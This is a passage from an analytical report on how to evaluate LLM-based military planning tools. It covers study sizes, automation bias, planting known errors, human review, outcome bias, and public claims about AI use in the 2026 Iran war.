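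A test of brigade planning should treat each staff as one observation, because officers on the same staff share their mistakes. Detecting a benefit of half a standard deviation would take 34 staffs of eight, or 272 officers, with each staff planning two different missions. A study that size is expensive, which helps explain why most of the evidence on larger planning tools comes from exercises that a college or command was running anyway.

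### The claim of 36 per cent faster mission analysis

A much more favourable result appears in publicity for Thunderforge, the planning system that Scale AI leads for two US commands. According to *Media Monitor*, independent testing found that planning teams completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups. This could be the most useful test so far, because most of the other evidence on large planning tools lacks control groups.

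The digest attributes the test only to "a leading defense research organization". It doesn't give the number of teams or the measure of quality, and it doesn't state that the teams were using Thunderforge. Scale AI's download page for the e-book behind the coverage advertises results from Thunderforge but doesn't name a tester either. Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (July 2026) urges NATO's European members to adopt similar agents, but it doesn't use the figure and leaves operational evidence to later papers. No public report of the test is known, so readers get the figure through the vendor.

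Without a report, even the basic figure is ambiguous, though the test may have been a good one. If mission analysis normally takes ten hours, "36 per cent faster" could mean 36 per cent less time, which is 6.4 hours, or 36 per cent more work per hour, which is about 7.4 hours. Even on the first reading, the saving is a smaller share of the whole planning process. If that process takes 30 hours, saving 3.6 of them shortens it by 12 per cent.

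"Equal" quality is harder to establish than a difference in speed. Suppose five teams used the tool, five didn't, and graders scored their briefs out of ten with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between the two averages would have a margin of error of about 2.9 points, so the groups could get the same average even if the tool made briefs nearly three points worse. To show that quality held up, the testers would have to decide beforehand how large a loss they would tolerate, say half a point, and then test enough teams to rule out a larger one.

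Scale AI is well placed to settle the matter. Its researchers led the work on MA-Bench, which has no human-written briefs for comparison, and the control groups in the 36 per cent test must have written such briefs. If the scenarios aren't classified, the company could write a rubric for them, have graders score both groups' briefs blind, and publish the results with the number of teams and their times.

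### A flawed plan at the Army War College

A plan from Donovan, Scale AI's assistant, nearly caused a team to lose a wargame at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes the game, which centred on the US Army's Pacific command and was part of a course for officers on theatre army staffs. Donovan ran GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers had discouraged the team from using generative AI at the start because of problems in earlier experiments.

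As soon as they had permission, the players asked Donovan for solutions. Its first plan looked valid but didn't account for limits on resources. The players built on it for about thirty minutes before they realised this, and even then one player deferred to the tool, saying, "The machine said it was okay."

Both anchoring and automation bias may have played a part here. Anchoring means staying close to the first idea one sees, whatever its source, while automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. The first half hour could reflect anchoring or just slow checking. The player's remark is a clearer case of automation bias because it came after the team had found the flaw.

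Wilcox and Metcalf observed only one team and call their evidence anecdotal. They don't report how another team did on the same problem without Donovan. Human staffs also overlook shortages and stick with their first ideas, so the team might have wasted half an hour on a bad plan of its own. A current model might have accounted for the resource limits, but people have less reason to check a tool that is nearly always right.

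Wilcox and Metcalf's other example is less convincing. In an exercise on 1 July 2025, the students, who were Army strategists, wrote policy proposals in response to a Chinese cyber-attack, and neither they nor Donovan brought up Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI can't reason beyond its data. But Taiwan was surely in the model's training data, the students missed it too, and the article doesn't report that anyone asked what the proposals had left out. The example is fair evidence that the tool didn't prompt people to think more widely, which matters if a staff is relying on it for that. The students also ended up with a much less aggressive policy than the tool had first recommended, which is the opposite of what automation bias would produce.

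They advise planners to think about a problem before putting it to the AI, and to "break" models in training to see the failures for themselves. Researchers could easily test the first suggestion. Half the teams would spend thirty minutes on their own outline before opening the tool, the other half would open it immediately, and all teams would have the same total time.

### Falling use at the Marine Corps staff college

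Planners can also get little from a tool because they stop using it. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) covers the 2024–25 academic year at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, where a small number of students had an LLM tool in four of five planning exercises. According to surveys and the vendor's usage data, students used it most during mission analysis and less in the later steps, which include developing and comparing COAs.

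Chapa and Cantu, a faculty member and a graduate of the college, think LLMs are most obviously useful when a team is collecting ideas, and less so when it is turning them into a plan. They found that students used the tool more outside their own specialties. For example, an Army artillery officer was much keener on it when he played a supply or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, more students worked in their own fields, and they often found the tool's answers redundant. Many also preferred to ask the person next to them, and most had too little experience with the tool to get much out of it.

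These explanations are plausible, but the exercises can't separate them. The largest exercise differed from the earlier ones in staff size, student roles and how new the tool was, any of which could have reduced its use. The exercises also had no reported control group, so the data show when students used the tool but not whether it improved their plans.

Students who kept using the tool in the later steps reported better answers, and Chapa and Cantu suggest that persistence led to the improvement. The same pattern could appear if students who got poor answers stopped using the tool. Suppose five students rate its answers 8 out of 10 and five rate them 4, for an average of 6. If the second five stop using the tool, the average rises to 8 even though nobody is getting better answers. Surveying the students who stopped would help distinguish the two explanations.

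Chapa and Cantu want planning teams to reorganise around the tool, with prepared prompts and fixed points at which the team must consider the AI's output. Better training seems sensible. Compulsory use is harder to justify on this evidence, since an expert who finds the answers redundant may be right, and the CAE/Dstl trial shows that reading even good suggestions has a drawback. It would be easy to test compulsory use next academic year by requiring it of only some teams.

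If officers turn to the tool mainly for subjects they don't know, they will often be the people least able to spot mistakes in its answers.

### Planting known errors

To measure automation bias, researchers need to see what planners do when the tool is wrong. Waiting for natural mistakes is slow, because if 3 per cent of drafts contain a serious error, a trial with 100 decisions yields only about three cases. The CAE/Dstl assistant made such mistakes, such as wrongly confirming that the user had extra armed units, but Price and colleagues don't report whether the participants believed it.

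Researchers can get more cases by planting errors, a method that can also test graders. They take a sound draft and change one thing, for example by claiming that a bridge can carry 100 vehicles an hour when the engineers' report gives 60. The planners also receive the report, so they can find the mistake. Other planners get the correct draft, and a third group gets no draft. With the earlier figures (70 per cent sound decisions alone, 90 with a correct draft and 40 with a flawed one), a correct draft raises the rate of sound decisions by 20 points and a flawed one lowers it by 30. All three groups need the same missions, because tools probably make more mistakes on hard problems, where people also do worse on their own.

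A fourth group, given the same flawed draft with a staff officer's name on it, would show whether planners accept the error because it comes from a machine. If 60 per cent accept it from the machine and 58 per cent accept it from the officer, planners are checking drafts badly whoever wrote them, and warning them about AI won't help much. If only 30 per cent accept it from the officer, they are trusting the machine too much.

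Some of the planted errors should be omissions, because omissions made up most of the failures in MA-Bench. A missing constraint is harder to notice than a wrong number, since nothing on the page looks out of place. The correct drafts matter just as much, because they show how often a planner rejects sound work. A planner who rejects nine out of ten flawed drafts and eight out of ten sound ones is barely distinguishing between them.

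The errors also have to be rare. If half the drafts are wrong, participants will soon check everything, which they wouldn't do with a tool that had worked well all week. One solution is to give each planner a run of good drafts followed by a single flawed one, but then each planner supplies only one observation. If 12 out of 20 planners accept the error, the acceptance rate is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 39 to 78 per cent.

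An eye tracker like the one in the CAE/Dstl trial would help show whether planners who accept the wrong bridge capacity have read the engineers' report. Some will never open it, while others will see its figure of 60 and still go with the draft. Displaying the source beside each figure might help those who don't open the report. The others need practice in overruling the tool.

Scale AI recommends recording the corrections and overrides that operators make while using its agents, then using that record to improve the system. Headquarters should do this because it takes little effort and covers real work, but the record contains only the errors that somebody noticed. Planting errors deliberately also shows how many the operators miss.

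### What human review can catch

The usual answer to these problems is that a person will check the machine's work. In its request for Thunderforge, the Pentagon asked for faster planning "while maintaining rigor and human judgment" (DefenseScoop, 2025), and Scale AI promised that its agents would always work under human oversight. After the second DASH experiment, Major General Claude told Breaking Defense that a human would have to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future to check that plans were viable and to make the decision.

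There are good reasons to have officers review the tool's COAs. Officers know things that aren't in the documents, and a review takes little effort compared with the harm a failed attack can do. The War College team, for example, found the flaw in Donovan's plan. How much protection review gives depends on how many errors reviewers catch. If 10 per cent of COAs contain a serious fault and reviewers catch 80 per cent of those, 2 per cent of all COAs get through with a fault. If they catch 30 per cent, 7 per cent get through. None of the published trials of these tools reports this catch rate.

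One reason to expect it to be low is that checking plans takes time. The War College players needed half an hour to notice a resource problem in one plan, and a tool that writes plans in seconds can produce hundreds in that time. Planners may also lack the expertise to catch errors. Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors are harder to catch and take more skill to correct, yet the Marine students relied on the tool most where they had the least skill. A staff can reduce this problem by having its logistics officer check the supply plan, even if someone else wrote the prompt.

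Reviewers may also have adopted the tool's framing of the problem before they start checking its plan. *The Agentic Coalition*, a vendor's paper, warns of "wrong influence" as well as wrong answers, meaning recommendations that shorten deliberation or draw attention away from something important. A reviewer who first reads the original order and lists what any sound plan must include can check the draft against that independent list. Testers could plant errors in drafts to see whether this step catches enough extra mistakes to justify the time.

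A trial of review should also include the tool working alone. Suppose staffs choose a sound COA 70 per cent of the time without the tool and 80 per cent when reviewing its drafts, while the tool alone does so 85 per cent of the time. Review would then be removing more good plans than bad ones, which a comparison of staffs with and without the tool would not show. Such a result would be a reason to change how staffs review, for instance by making officers point to a specific fault before they reject a draft. It would not be a reason to let the software decide, since Price and colleagues describe human oversight as a basic legal and ethical requirement in military use, regardless of its effect on performance.

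## Using battles, exercises and operations as evidence of plan quality

The most natural test of a COA is to carry it out and see whether the army wins. But the result depends on much more than the plan, and a commander can try only one plan at a time.

### Why a result is weak evidence about a plan

Suppose the mission is again to seize an airport within three hours. The commander rejects a drop onto the runway, lands the paratroopers a few kilometres away, and takes the airport in two hours. The chosen COA worked, but the runway drop might have taken one hour and led to fewer deaths. Nobody can know, because nobody can fight the same battle again with the other plan. The outcome a different choice would have produced is called a counterfactual. Comparing two COAs requires both outcomes, but a real operation shows only the outcome of the chosen COA.

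Inspecting the battlefield afterwards may not show how a rejected plan would have fared, because the enemy may have been reacting to the plan that was used. For example, officers who discover that the enemy left the southern road undefended all afternoon may conclude that the rejected southern attack would have been easy. But the defenders may have left the road undefended because the attack came from the north, and they would probably have moved to defend it against an attack from the south.

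The force may not have followed the plan either. If a bridge collapses and a battalion commander finds a ford, that officer deserves more credit for the victory than the COA does. A good COA can also fail because a company gets lost at night.

Chance also affects whether a plan succeeds. Suppose sound plans succeed 60 per cent of the time and mediocre ones 50 per cent, and an evaluator initially thinks a plan is equally likely to be either. After a success, the probability that the plan was sound is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5), or 55 per cent. After a failure, it is 44 per cent. One battle should therefore change the evaluator's estimate by only about five percentage points.

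Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result instead of by what the decision maker could have known. It often leads people to change their minds about a plan by much more than one result justifies. A plan with an 80 per cent chance of success fails one time in five, and after a failure, a risk that the commander knowingly accepted can look like recklessness. An army that judges machine-written plans this way could abandon a useful tool after one defeat or buy a poor one after one victory.

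### How many operations a comparison needs

Averaging over many operations reduces the effect of chance, but it takes a lot of them. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates with two kinds of plan, the number of operations needed in each group is roughly:

n ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. For success rates of 60 and 50 per cent, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 385. A slightly more exact version gives 388, so the comparison takes about 390 operations with machine-written COAs and 390 with staff-written ones. Larger differences need fewer:

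| Success rates compared | Operations needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 1,565 |
| 50% and 60% | 388 |
| 50% and 70% | 93 |
| 50% and 80% | 39 |
| 50% and 90% | 20 |

If a training centre hosted ten brigades a year, and each fought one battle that counted towards the comparison, detecting the 10-point difference would take 78 years, and the models would be out of date within the first year.

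The operations planned with and without the tool also have to be comparable. Suppose easy missions succeed 80 per cent of the time and hard ones 40 per cent, regardless of who writes the plan. If three quarters of the missions planned with the tool are easy, but one quarter of those planned without it are, the success rates will be 70 and 50 per cent. The tool appears to add 20 percentage points although it has no effect, and collecting more operations of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

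Counting strikes instead of operations adds little evidence about the quality of a plan. The strikes on 13,000 targets early in the Iran war can show how often weapons hit what they were aimed at. But they shared an enemy, a set of intelligence sources and a campaign plan, so as a test of that plan they are much closer to one observation than to 13,000.

### Ten disguised scenarios

Past battles seem to avoid the wait for results, because their outcomes are already known. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis, 2026) compared three LLMs with six military officers on ten scenarios, using a method called the Causal Military Decision Evaluation Framework (CMDEF). The models were OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, and DeepSeek R1, all well behind current models. The officers were two new second lieutenants,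 two captains with about 15 years of service, and two colonels with more than 32.

An LLM that recognises a battle can repeat what happened instead of reasoning about the situation. The researchers therefore removed names, dates and places. The German counterattack at Salerno in September 1943 became "Operation Granite Passage", the Americans became "Side A (Defenders)", and a Sherman became a "Medium Tank". The terrain, forces and objectives stayed the same.

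Each participant then answered a series of prompts asking for an assessment of both sides, three opening strategies for each side, a debate among advisers, a detailed plan, and an explanation of why the battle ended as it did. The researchers had listed about 30 facts for each scenario, such as which side took an objective or when reinforcements arrived. Two trained officers checked the answers against this list without knowing which participant had written each answer.

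The scoring uses three measures. Precision is the share of a participant's counted claims that were correct, and recall is the share of the listed facts that the participant mentioned. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On Salerno, o3 stated 26 of the 30 facts, missed four and made three claims that contradicted the evidence. Its precision was 26/29, its recall was 26/30, and its F1 was 0.881. The averages over all ten scenarios were:

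| Participant | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain 2 | 0.923 | 0.869 | 0.893 |
| Colonel 1 | 0.912 | 0.859 | 0.882 |
| Colonel 2 | 0.917 | 0.841 | 0.876 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.920 | 0.838 | 0.874 |
| o3 | 0.908 | 0.829 | 0.865 |
| Captain 1 | 0.895 | 0.835 | 0.860 |
| Second lieutenant 1 | 0.903 | 0.809 | 0.849 |
| Second lieutenant 2 | 0.913 | 0.795 | 0.847 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.872 | 0.753 | 0.806 |

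The gap of 0.019 between the best officer and the best model is about one fact per scenario. For example, a participant who had found 25 facts and made two false claims would gain 0.019 by finding one more fact. The two annotators disagreed on 28 of 315 facts before resolving their differences, or nearly three in a list of 30. Doumanas and colleagues ran no significance tests and say only that the scores were close, which is fair. The models were much faster, with Claude averaging about a minute per scenario and the colonels about an hour.

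One problem with the study as a test against history is that at least two of its ten "historical battles" never happened. NATO and the Warsaw Pact didn't fight on the North German Plain in 1977, and the Soviet Union didn't invade Yugoslavia in 1969. The scenarios come from GHQ, a company that makes miniatures for wargames. The "facts" of an invented battle can only be what a game designer or researcher thought would happen, so agreeing with them isn't evidence of predicting a real result.

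The invented battles also weaken the test of whether the scenarios were well disguised. The researchers asked the models to name the battle behind each scenario, and the models failed all ten times, but they could not have correctly named a battle that never took place. In the published Salerno example, the model compared the scenario with river crossings in the Second World War, so it identified the right war.

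All nine participants correctly named the winner of all ten scenarios, so the test can't distinguish good planners from bad ones. The perfect scores also suggest that the descriptions, which included each side's forces, weaknesses and victory conditions, made the winner fairly obvious. Real commanders rarely get such a complete account of the enemy.

The models answered each scenario five times, but the researchers scored only the fifth answer. They give conflicting reasons for this, writing in one passage that they chose the fifth run before the experiment because earlier runs could be unstable, and in another that they chose it because it was the most complete and coherent. If they chose it in advance, the choice was harmless, although the fifth run had no reason to be better than the first because each run started in a fresh session. If they chose it for its quality, the models' scores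 are too high. All five sets of answers are public, so someone could score the other four to see how much the results vary.

The agreement figures also need checking. The study reports a total of 300 facts in some places and 315 in others. Scoring nine participants on 300 facts takes 2,700 verdicts, but the published agreement statistic covers only 315.

Even a flawless version of this test would not measure planning, because participants proposed strategies but scored points only for matching the listed facts. An officer who found a better plan than the one in the scenario's history would get no credit for it and might lose points for predicting a different battle. The planning prompt also asked participants to adapt to invented surprises, such as a supply failure. The researchers scored those answers against the original facts, so a sensible adaptation could count as an error.

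CMDEF is therefore reasonable evidence that 2025 models could analyse a tidy description of a battle about as thoroughly as an officer, but very weak evidence that their COAs would win. Doumanas and colleagues mostly recommend using LLMs to support officers. They also suggest that an LLM could stand in for a commander who has been killed, which nothing in the test supports.

### The 101st Airborne's rotation at Fort Polk

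Training centres come closer to real operations because soldiers carry out the plan against an enemy who fights back. The 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, whose staff used AI to draft orders at Fort Polk, trained there in April 2026. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, gave that month in a briefing on 25 June, transcribed in Wright's *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation* (2026). DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026) includes an Army photograph of the exercise dated 13 April. The staff officers' article for the Modern War Institute gives no date but almost certainly describes the same rotation.

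The brigade didn't use LLMs to develop COAs. Bell's reason was that LLMs don't understand three-dimensional space well enough. His staff officers say instead that the commander and staff should decide where to mass forces and which risks to accept. The difference matters for future policy because a model that was much better with maps would address Bell's objection but not theirs.

The staff used AI for much of the work around the COA, including extracting tasks and deadlines from the division's order, drafting products and generating difficult questions about the finished plan, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. The brigade produced three full operations orders in about 23 hours each. Bell said it could send its battalions a warning order within half an hour of receiving the division's order, while his officers say within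 an hour. They may be referring to different versions of the document.

According to Bell, the time saved went partly into staff wargaming, which averaged a little over four hours, enough for nearly two three-turn games by the Army's timings. The order for the defence was ready 72 hours ahead, whereas a brigade at the centre normally publishes it at about the time the enemy's scouts set out. The battalions used the extra days to rehearse, build every planned obstacle and then add more. The defence held through three chemical attacks and an attempt to breach it with robots.

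This is decent evidence that a prepared brigade can get orders out early with AI doing much of the drafting. An order's publication time is easy to verify and depends on fewer things than the result of a battle does. But Bell was describing his own unit, and he compared it with what usually happens, not with a particular brigade given the same mission. His staff had also spent a year building its tools and practising with them, and some of that practice would have made the staff faster without AI.

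The reason the defence held is much harder to identify. The brigade brought more than 500 drones and new electronic warfare equipment, which helped locate where the enemy was preparing to breach. It wired the equipment inside its two command posts instead of using Wi-Fi, hid the posts in gullies and moved them every 18 to 30 hours, and Bell said the enemy never found either one. Any of these could have been decisive. If half of all defences at the centre hold anyway, a single success is not surprising.

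The rotation can't show whether LLM-written COAs would have been better or worse, because the brigade didn't try any. At most, the result supports a COA that officers wrote by hand. The staff also used cloud tools on unclassified networks. The officers warn that an enemy might cut such connections in wartime, which could leave a staff slower than one that had never relied on them.

### AI planning tools in the Iran war

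The 2026 war with Iran has produced many claims about military AI, but most are about targeting. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) sets out a process that helps separate the two. At US Central Command, which runs the war:

1. The commander asks for options.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places that forces must not strike.
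3. A specialist matches targets with weapons.
4. A lawyer advises on the consequences.
5. The plans directorate turns the database into a war plan.
6. The operations staff issue orders to the units.

COA development, as staffs use the term, happens mostly in step 5. Maven does most of its known work in steps 2 and 3, and also assesses damage after a strike. An LLM within Maven seems to serve mainly as an interface to its other software. The article cites journalist Shashank Joshi's criticism that the system offers "operational excellence" without a "causal mechanism" linking targets to the aims of the war, a link that a COA is supposed to supply.

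Some official statements describe AI doing more than picking targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Maven generated courses of action for strike units, covering the direction of attack and the munitions. This goes further than matching a weapon to a target, but each course of action is still a plan for one strike.

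Stanley also gave a sworn statement in June about Grok, the LLM from Elon Musk's company xAI. The statement credits the technology with helping US forces use more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, but press accounts differ on which technology it means. *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP story in Space War, gives the credit to Maven as a whole, while Fields (2026), in *Pentagon AI chief*, applies the same words to Grok. If AFP is right, the figure is very weak evidence about the LLM, because much of Maven is older software that doesn't need one. Fields also quotes Stanley as writing that the model supports "military planning workflows" and red-teaming. That could include COA development, or it could mean formatting documents.

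CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documents that list "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" among Maven's six basic capabilities. This shows that the company offers such a feature, but not that commanders used its plans. The most direct claim about planning is in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, which quotes a Washington Post report, based on unnamed sources, that Maven and Claude were "turning weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations". However, the same passage is about suggesting and ranking hundreds of targets, so "battle planning" may mean planning strikes.

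Pentagon leaders also reportedly used Claude in planning the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The raid succeeded, but no public account shows which parts of the plan, if any, Claude wrote.

AI also helped with jobs that involve neither targeting nor COAs. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) covers software that experts built alongside US Transportation Command staff during the war. *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) describes a tool that converts top-secret intelligence to a lower classification and sends it to aircrews in two or three seconds, instead of 20 to 30 minutes. Lieutenant General Michael Conley told a Senate committee that data indicated the tool had saved "a lot of aircraft".

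Conley's claim is plausible, since a pilot who learns about a missile battery sooner can avoid it. But counting the aircraft saved means estimating how many Iran would have shot down without the tool, and Conley gave no figures. Iran had shot down only two American aircraft by mid-May, which could be due to good warnings, weak air defences or careful routes.

People also disagree about the war's outcome. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said his forces achieved their military objectives in under 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region, according to the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. But O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reported that nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces and few oil tankers were getting through the Strait of Hormuz. Former officials told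 O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what they were meant to do. One of them, Steven Feldstein, said leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

Cooper and Feldstein could both be right, because they are judging different objectives. But neither assessment can be used to grade AI-written COAs. AI probably helped plan individual strikes, but no public evidence shows whether a commander adopted a campaign plan written by an LLM.

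### What secrecy withholds

Cooper said AI could cut work that took hours or days to seconds, but DefenseScoop noted that he didn't name the systems. Central Command's published lists of equipment used in the war leave out Maven and include the line "special capabilities we can't list here!" The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, notes that details of Claude's use in operational planning and battlefield simulations aren't public.

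To judge the COAs, an evaluator would need to know which model wrote them and see the prompts, the drafts, and the information the model had at the time. The evaluator would also need to know what the officers changed, and which options the commander rejected and why. Without the drafts, outsiders can't tell a COA that a commander used almost unchanged from one that the staff completely rewrote, since both would be described publicly as "AI-assisted planning".

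The public information is also selective. Stanley spoke about Maven at a conference held by Palantir, the company that makes it. The government submitted his sworn statement to help defend an xAI data centre against an environmental lawsuit. Lying under oath is a crime, so the basic facts are probably accurate, but the statement was meant to show that the technology was valuable, so he had little reason to mention bad plans.

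Critics' attention is also selective. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval might not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. That hearing, too, concentrated on targeting, where mistakes are visible and deadly and so attract much more notice than a dull COA that wasted a week would.

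The Pentagon can evaluate the tools itself despite the secrecy. It could also publish totals, such as how many COAs its models drafted, how many the staffs rejected, and how many contained a serious error, without revealing any plan.

### Recording forecasts and rejected options

Staffs could learn more from each operation by recording forecasts before it starts. For a river crossing, they might give an 80 per cent chance that the first company is across by 06:00, a 70 per cent chance of losing fewer than five vehicles, and a 60 per cent chance that the enemy commits its reserve to the north. Each forecast needs a time stamp so that nobody can adjust it afterwards.

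One operation then gives several results instead of a single win or loss. Evaluators can compute the Brier score, or check whether events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Out of 50 such forecasts, about 35 should come true. If the forecasts are independent, any number from 29 to 41 is consistent with chance, but forecasts from the same battle usually aren't independent.

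Staffs also have to agree in advance on how to treat forecasts when the plan changes. If at 05:00 the commander cancels the crossing, the forecast for 06:00 can no longer be tested. Without a rule, a staff could quietly drop the forecasts that were about to fail. Forecast accuracy shows whether the commander got an honest picture of the risks when choosing a plan, but not whether the plan was good, since a staff could correctly predict that its own attack will fail.

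A log should record every COA the commander saw, who or what wrote it, and the reason for any rejection. Suppose the staff rejected a machine-written COA because they thought a bridge was too weak for tanks, and engineers later found that it could carry them. Evaluators could then tell from the log that the reason was wrong, but not whether the COA would have won. They could also have officers grade the rejected COAs blind, or run them in a simulator with the enemy's true starting positions, though the simulator's errors could affect the results.

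The 101st Airborne's staff officers recommend keeping a single authoritative copy of each product, using version control and naming a person to validate each type of product. They recommend this to prevent confusion during planning, but the same records would let an evaluator trace a phase line back to the model or officer who drew it.

### Random assignment in exercises

Researchers can use repeated exercises to estimate how rejected plans would have turned out on average. Forecasts and logs can't supply those outcomes. A training centre could randomly choose which brigades receive machine-written COAs as well as their own, then give every brigade the same mission, ground and opposing force. The opposing force shouldn't know which brigades received the machine-written COAs, because it might fight them differently.

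When a commander in an exercise considers a staff COA and a machine COA equally good, the organisers could also choose one at random for the brigade to carry out. By comparing results over many exercises, they could estimate which source writes better plans in these close cases. The method wouldn't cover cases in which one plan is clearly worse, but commanders need the least help with those.

Exercises should measure more than who won, because a win-or-loss result discards most of the information. With a graded measure, such as the share of the force that reaches the objective on time, detecting a benefit of half a standard deviation takes about 64 exercises in each group. That is far fewer than 390, but still too many for one training centre to run before the AI models change. Smaller exercises, in which staffs plan and fight on computers, could be run often enough to make the comparison.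 A few full rotations could then test whether soldiers in the field can carry out the plans.

### Reviewing the reasoning

After an operation, armies hold an after-action review to discuss what happened and why. To limit outcome bias, reviewers could read only what the staff knew when it chose the COA, and grade the COA before learning the result. Officers who took part in the battle already know how it ended, so the graders have to come from elsewhere.

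An experiment could measure how much the reported result affects such grades. The organisers would give two groups of reviewers the same file, tell one group that the attack succeeded and the other that it failed, and compare the grades. If the averages were 7.5 and 5.5 out of 10, the reported result alone would account for the two-point difference.

Reviewers of a machine-written COA should check each claim against the source documents instead of relying on the model's explanation, which may sound plausible but have little to do with how the model produced the plan. They should also separate the plan from its execution by asking whether the plan's assumptions were correct, whether the units followed the orders, and where the commander departed from them.

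A targeting error early in the Iran war shows why the information behind a decision deserves as much attention as the result. On 28 February, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Defense One, the preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door but was fenced off some time between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed the change. Klare says it is unclear whether AI played a part, and officials told the New York Times that human error was the more likely cause.

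The target's record was about a decade out of date, regardless of who or what selected the target, and a reviewer could have discovered this before the strike. Investigators could now count the other targets based on equally old records, including those where the missile did hit a military site.
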